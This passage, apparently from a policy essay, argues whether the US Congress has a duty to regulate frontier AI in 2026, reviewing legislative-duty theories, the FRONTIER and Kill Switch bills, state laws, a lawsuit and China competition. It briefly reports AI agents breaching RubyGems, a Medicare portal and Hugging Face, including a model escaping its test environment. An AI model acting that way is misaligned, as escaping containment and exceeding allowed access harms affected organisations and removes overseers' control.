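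### A duty to consider and a duty to enact

One reply to Waldron is that a legislature may not have to pass any particular law, but must inquire into a grave danger, deliberate about it and decide. Legislatures often fail to act without deciding anything, as when a committee chair never schedules a bill and the other members never vote on it. Such inaction does not show equal respect for citizens' views, because nobody has counted them.

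Waldron's own *Principles of Legislation* (2006) supports this reply. He held there that lawmakers have a duty to take care when they make law, because so much depends on it. If declining to regulate also exercises lawmaking authority, as proponents of the democratic objection insist, then it should require the same care. These proponents can't defend inaction as a lawmaking decision and then deny that the legislature owes reasons for it.

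People also disagree about what deserves attention. A national legislature may receive thousands of bills and can't debate them all, so a committee chair who sets one aside may have made a reasonable choice. But an unnecessary study would do much less harm than a missed danger could. If a $100 million study finds no danger, those who doubted the threat have lost $1 each. Refusing the study could leave everyone exposed to a disaster that a law would have prevented. The German test for warnings seems a reasonable starting point, as long as lawmakers also look into strong evidence that nobody can yet explain.

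The German parliament did not neglect the question of the Kalkar reactor, whether one sees the outcome as a waste of money or a lucky escape. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982) contains a majority recommendation on whether to start the reactor and a separate one from the minority. The two sides never agreed. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never received an operating licence because the party governing the state had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in 1991.

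A duty to consider is also too weak by itself. Lawmakers could keep commissioning studies while people remain at risk, so they need to set a date for a vote.

Sometimes the duty to enact survives as well. Waldron's argument applies to honest disagreement, and legislators may still agree about a lot. Suppose nearly all of them accept the estimate of how dangerous the technology is, and agree that either the tests or the licences would prevent most of the deaths at a reasonable cost. If they disagree only about which law is better, they have a reason to vote between the two, but not to pass neither. A legislator who votes against both because a donor asked him to isn't expressing a sincere view of the danger that others should respect.

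## Applying the accounts to frontier AI and the US Congress

In September 2026 several people who build frontier AI warned in public that it might kill everyone. By early December Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Whether Congress has broken a duty to regulate depends on how well founded the warnings are and on what such a duty would be based on.

### The warnings and the incidents

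On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned after four months as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave up his equity in the company (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Common Dreams also quotes their colleague Samuel Marks, who said developers keep going partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals.

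On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police". On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block the training or release of a model. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

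The warnings followed several attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without supervision. In May OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service for distributing software (Wimbish and Dayen, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, 2026). In June another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model involved had escaped from OpenAI's closed test environment, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

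These attacks fell far short of extinction, but they are evidence for one part of the warning, that AI systems already do serious things their makers neither intended nor stopped in time.

### Federal bills and state laws

Members of Congress have proposed three main responses. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the larger companies would have to publish a safety framework, report dangerous incidents and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would also have to let a licensed private organisation judge whether their precautions were good enough. If that organisation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to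 refer the matter to the commerce secretary. A catastrophe here means an incident that could kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for 90 days at a time.

The bill defines "good enough" as precautions that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a fairly weak standard, because a model that produced many cures could meet it even if its maker skipped a cheap test that would have removed most of the danger. Anyone who thinks people have a right to reasonable care should want a stricter one.

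Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack, but Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so the same attack might not trigger the new power.

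The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much more drastic. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Some violations could carry 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

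Three states have already passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

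Opponents of such laws have repeatedly tried to override them, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

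The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also bar states from placing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Trahan's office names the three state laws as the targets of this ban. In November, however, she published an outline that would let state laws stricter than the federal one remain in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not signed on to her changes.

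The European Union acted earlier. Its AI Act of 2024 has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Makers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to as late as December 2027.

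### The suit against five companies

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in a state court in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new models. According to Boston 25 News, the nonprofits allege that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computer systems.

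Under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups say the danger has forced them to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a case brought by a doctors' association. The groups may therefore get further than Tamlyn Hunt did in federal court in Hawaii.

The nonprofits argue that the companies are breaking existing law, not that Congress or anyone else had a duty to regulate. Common Dreams describes their aim as a freeze until there are guardrails. If a judge granted one, it would work much like the German ruling that stopped the insulin factory, because the companies would then need a statute to carry on. But a judge who allowed the companies to resume would have to decide what counts as safe without inspectors or detailed rules, and the order would bind only the five defendants.

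### The argument for a duty

The accounts of the duty to regulate can all be attached to one argument:

1. Frontier AI is a grave hazard.
2. Only public law can deal with it.
3. Congress is able to act.
4. No stronger reason defeats the duty.
5. So Congress must act.

Even if the first four statements are all true, Congress might have only an excellent reason to pass a law, not a duty to do so. Natural lawyers base the duty on the legislature's care of the community, Locke on its duty to preserve society, and trustee theorists on the power that lawmakers hold for the public. Defenders of a right to life base it on what the state owes each person at risk.

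The U.S. Constitution doesn't expressly require Congress to regulate frontier AI. It gives Congress power over interstate commerce, which is enough to pass all three bills. The duty to regulate would therefore be moral, unless Robin West is right that legislators should read one into the Constitution, or the United States owes it under the human rights treaty it ratified in 1992.

### Whether the hazard is grave

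Trump rejects the first premise. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, has said that loss of control is a legitimate worry, but that the companies hype it far beyond the evidence. He thinks Anthropic wants "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but their smaller rivals can't.

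Some Democrats doubt the warnings too. One senior member told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility.

These doubts are reasonable, because nobody has measured the probability that AI will kill everyone. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and people who think AI is the most important technology in history are more likely than others to take a job building it. Warnings can also serve a company's interests by making its product sound impressive to investors.

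But Trump's suspicion and Sacks's are hard to reconcile. Companies have no selfish reason to ask for regulation that would bankrupt them. If it would instead protect them from competition, they do have one, and their request is weak evidence of danger. Neither explanation applies to Coxon, who gave up his shares. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Cruz and Sacks have shared posts suggesting that he coordinated with activist groups. Coxon says the decision was his own, and coordination would not make his warning false.

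The sceptics also need the estimate to be wrong by a very large factor. If Hubinger is right, each American has about a 1% chance per year of being killed by AI, a thousand times the risk in the hypothetical country of 100 million. If he overstates the danger a hundredfold, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. In a country of 340 million, that is 34,000 expected deaths a year, roughly as many as die on American roads. At $10 million per expected death, a law that removed a tenth of this risk would be worth $34 billion a year.

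Because this sum multiplies a guess by a large population, the warning must also pass the German judges' test of coherence. It does much better here than the black hole theory did. Many experts in the field share the worry, and AI agents have already escaped from a test and attacked other companies. Nobody has shown that a more capable system would kill people, but this evidence seems enough to require an inquiry, and probably cheap precautions too.

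The accounts differ in how strong this premise must be. A trustee must investigate a serious danger even if he only suspects it, so the trustee theory can apply even if the sceptics are probably right. Locke's law of nature gives extinction the most weight, because it puts the survival of society first. An individual's right to life requires a foreseeable threat to that person. Such rights were doubtful in the hypothetical country because each person's risk was small, but that is much less of a problem here.

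Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer the most thoughtful alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. On this view, a model that proves hard theorems may still be a long way from running the world, and society will have some time to adapt.

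### Whether only public law can deal with it

Finnis's argument for authority gives the second premise the most support. Marks's explanation of why developers carry on describes a real instance of the problem facing the five companies that each gain by skipping tests. Each developer would be safer if all of them slowed down, but one that slows down alone may give the lead to a competitor it trusts less. Amodei makes the same point in demanding a legal mandate.

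Opponents reject this premise. Trump's policy has mostly been to let the companies regulate themselves. Wimbish and Dayen question why Congress should panic when the government could use existing laws, and they think mass panic is the worst setting for making good policy. They also worry that a coordinated slowdown would amount to a cartel. The November suit tests their suggestion to use existing laws, because the nonprofits are using an old statute against a new danger.

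The executive has tried using existing law as well. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which it considered too good at hacking. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody until the department relented on 30 June. The government can therefore stop a model without a new statute, but the available tools are clumsy. Lieu complains that current law defines no thresholds of risk and offers no option between inaction and a shutdown. Under Green's theory, the president might have the duty to govern here if he were the one able to do it, but Congress is the body that can give him better tools.

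Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan instead urge institutional reform and call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks. A rule for a handful of large developers does little about a model that anyone can download, but secure computers make a hospital safer whoever attacks it. Sacks similarly complains that audits designed for giant companies don't work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves.

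This is a serious objection to particular bills but a much weaker one to a duty on Congress, because resilience needs public law too. Hospitals and water companies may not pay for protection that mostly benefits other people, and only Congress can authorize federal spending. Resilience also helps more against an attack that hospitals can recover from than against the loss of control that Hubinger fears. Someone persuaded by the three researchers should conclude that Congress must act and that the FRONTIER Act addresses only part of the problem.

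### Whether Congress is able to act

Speaker Mike Johnson, who leads the House until January, said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, when the House had one more week in session before a six-week break. He was right that a week is too short to write a good law, and the bills show the risks of haste. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that existing models already meet this part of the definition, and the penalties include prison.

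But the excuse is only temporary. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI safety bill in 2023, so the subject wasn't new. After the insulin ruling, the German parliament passed a long and disputed statute on gene technology in under eight months. If Congress worked at that speed from the date of Coxon's resignation, it would have a law by May 2027.

Political division is harder to overcome. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will need four more senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. To override a veto by Trump, they would need about 31 more representatives and 11 more senators than they will have.

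A majority of senators could change the rule on ending debate, so that rule doesn't make Congress unable to act. The veto is different because it belongs to someone outside Congress. If Trump vetoes a bill and too few Republicans vote to override him, members who voted for it can fairly say they did what they could. This excuses failing to make a law, but not failing to pass a bill. Trump may not veto every measure, since he has said he favours kill switches, and Republicans co-sponsored two of the three bills.

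Accounts that start from ability, such as Green's, depend most on this premise. The trustee theory depends on it least, because even a deadlocked Congress can hold hearings, hire experts and publish its findings.

### Whether a stronger reason defeats the duty

The strongest reason against regulating is competition with China. Sacks predicts that if models have to wait for government approval, as new medicines and aircraft do, "China's gonna win". Trump has warned that burdensome rules could make the United States lose the technology race. The worry matters even to someone who cares only about preventing extinction, because the law might make a disaster more likely if it slows American companies and a less careful Chinese company builds superintelligence first.

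Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if an American company builds it first without a safety law, 5% if an American company builds it first under one, and 20% if a Chinese company builds it first. Without the law, there is a 10% chance that a Chinese company builds it first, so the total risk is 11%. The law lowers that total as long as the chance of a Chinese company building it first stays below 40%. If the law raises that chance to 20%, the total risk falls to 8%.

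These numbers are invented. The law would be even easier to justify if Chinese companies are no more careless than American ones, and harder to justify if a Chinese victory would be terrible for other reasons. But the calculation shows that "China might win" isn't enough by itself to reject the law. An opponent also has to claim that the law would slow American companies a great deal or make them hardly any safer. That claim is plausible for a long pause, but much less so for a kill switch or a yearly audit.

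Congress can also seek an agreement with China. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the government to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Even if no government can remove the danger alone, each may still have a duty to do its part.

Natural law theory is the most favorable account for opponents of regulation, because a legislature that pursues the common good has to consider national security, cures and economic growth as well as safety. An individual right to life is less favorable to them, since people don't normally lose a right whenever others would benefit from ignoring it. But a legislature that recognizes this right still has to weigh the risks if the law would expose the same people to a greater danger from abroad. Libertarians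 will object to requiring advance approval of models, but they can't easily argue that the models are only the companies' concern if the danger falls on billions of people who never agreed to it.

Regulatory capture is an objection to badly designed laws. The FRONTIER Act is designed to avoid it by placing its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent spending on AI. Most of these duties would not apply to start-ups, so the bill would also do little about a dangerous model from a small company.

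### Three test cases

The table shows what each account implies about three things Congress might do, assuming all four premises hold. It distinguishes a failure to consider the danger properly from a failure to enact a law.

| Account | Doing nothing | Relying on the companies' own rules | Barring state laws without a federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural law | Failure to enact | Failure to enact, unless Congress checks the rules and stands ready to replace them | Failure to enact |
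| Liberal (Locke, Shiffrin) | Failure to enact | Failure to enact | Failure to enact |
| Trustee | Failure to consider | Failure to consider | Failure to enact |
| Individual right to life | Failure to enact | Failure to enact | Failure to enact |

Someone who rejects the first premise will not count any of these cases as a failure to enact. She may still have to accept the trustee theory's conclusion about doing nothing, because she should be able to explain why she is so sure.

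#### Doing nothing

Congress has taken a few steps. A Senate subcommittee led by Republican Josh Hawley is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and in November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. But according to one critic quoted by Common Dreams, when the warnings came, the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. The FRONTIER Act has sat in committee since July.

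On the trustee theory, the outgoing Congress already seems to have breached its duty of care. Individual members have been careful, but the duty falls on the institution, which hasn't examined the danger and explained its decision. The incoming Congress could correct this within months.

Whether there is also a failure to enact depends on how long a reasonable legislature would need. Natural law theorists and defenders of a right to life can accept that lawmakers may choose between audits, kill switches and licences, but not that they may delay indefinitely because they can't decide. Even German judges, who usually defer to parliament, say that a state breaks its duty if it does nothing about a threat to life.

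Voters don't seem to have released Congress from the duty either. More than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This doesn't establish what they wanted Congress to do, but it makes inaction hard to defend as respect for public opinion.

#### Relying on the companies' own rules

The September accord is better than nothing. Companies understand their models better than Congress does, and they can change their rules in a week. Anthropic said publicly in November that it had postponed training its next model by six weeks, though no law required it to.

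Such rules are weak because, as the companies themselves say, each can abandon its promises if a rival pulls ahead. A Public Citizen official pointed out in September that no federal agency could investigate a serious AI incident, so nobody outside the companies can check whether they keep their word. A trustee may use an agent but has to supervise it, and Congress has no means of supervising the companies. Under the trustee theory, this is a failure to consider, even if the companies are behaving well.

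Natural law theorists would let Congress rely on the accord if Congress first passed a statute, perhaps a short one, giving someone the power to inspect the companies and replace the rules. Meeting the European judges' requirements for dangerous activities, which include licensing and supervision, would take a longer statute. Shiffrin's view is the strictest, because she holds that even an accord that worked perfectly would be no substitute for democratic law.

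A private slowdown may also need Congress's help, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei has asked for the biggest companies to be allowed to coordinate. If Congress wants to rely on voluntary rules, it might have to legislate to make them lawful.

#### Barring state laws without a replacement

The Senate refused to preempt state AI laws in 2025, by a vote of 99 to 1. Industry groups still want a single national rule, and they have reasonable arguments for it. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025. A frontier model is also the same product in every state, so it would be odd if fifty legislatures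 each had to decide how to test it.

These arguments support replacing state laws with a federal one, but not removing them without a replacement. Only a few state laws concern catastrophic risks, so Congress could harmonise the rest and leave those few in place.

This case is the easiest for every account, because Congress would be acting. It couldn't blame a crowded calendar or a lack of votes, since it would have found the time and the votes to pass the ban. Justice Brennan argued in *DeShaney* that a state that displaces other sources of help takes on a responsibility it might not otherwise have had. People who deny that a legislature must protect anyone can still accept that it mustn't stop others from trying to. A trustee who dismissed the lifeboat crew without hiring another would be in breach however long he had thought about it, so under the trustee theory Congress would be failing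 in a duty to enact protections, not only in a duty to consider them.

The opponent's best reply is that the state laws do almost nothing. They mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and a company can publish a bad plan. If the laws prevented no deaths, abolishing them would cause none. But legislatures learn from incident reports that AI agents have begun breaking out of tests, so abolishing the laws would also make it harder for Congress to consider the danger.

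A federal statute could also create this situation by accident. If a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's duties on developers but left its bar on state laws in force, nobody would be regulating frontier models. Congress could prevent this by providing that the bar lapses if the duties do. Trahan's November outline would also reduce the problem by letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one.
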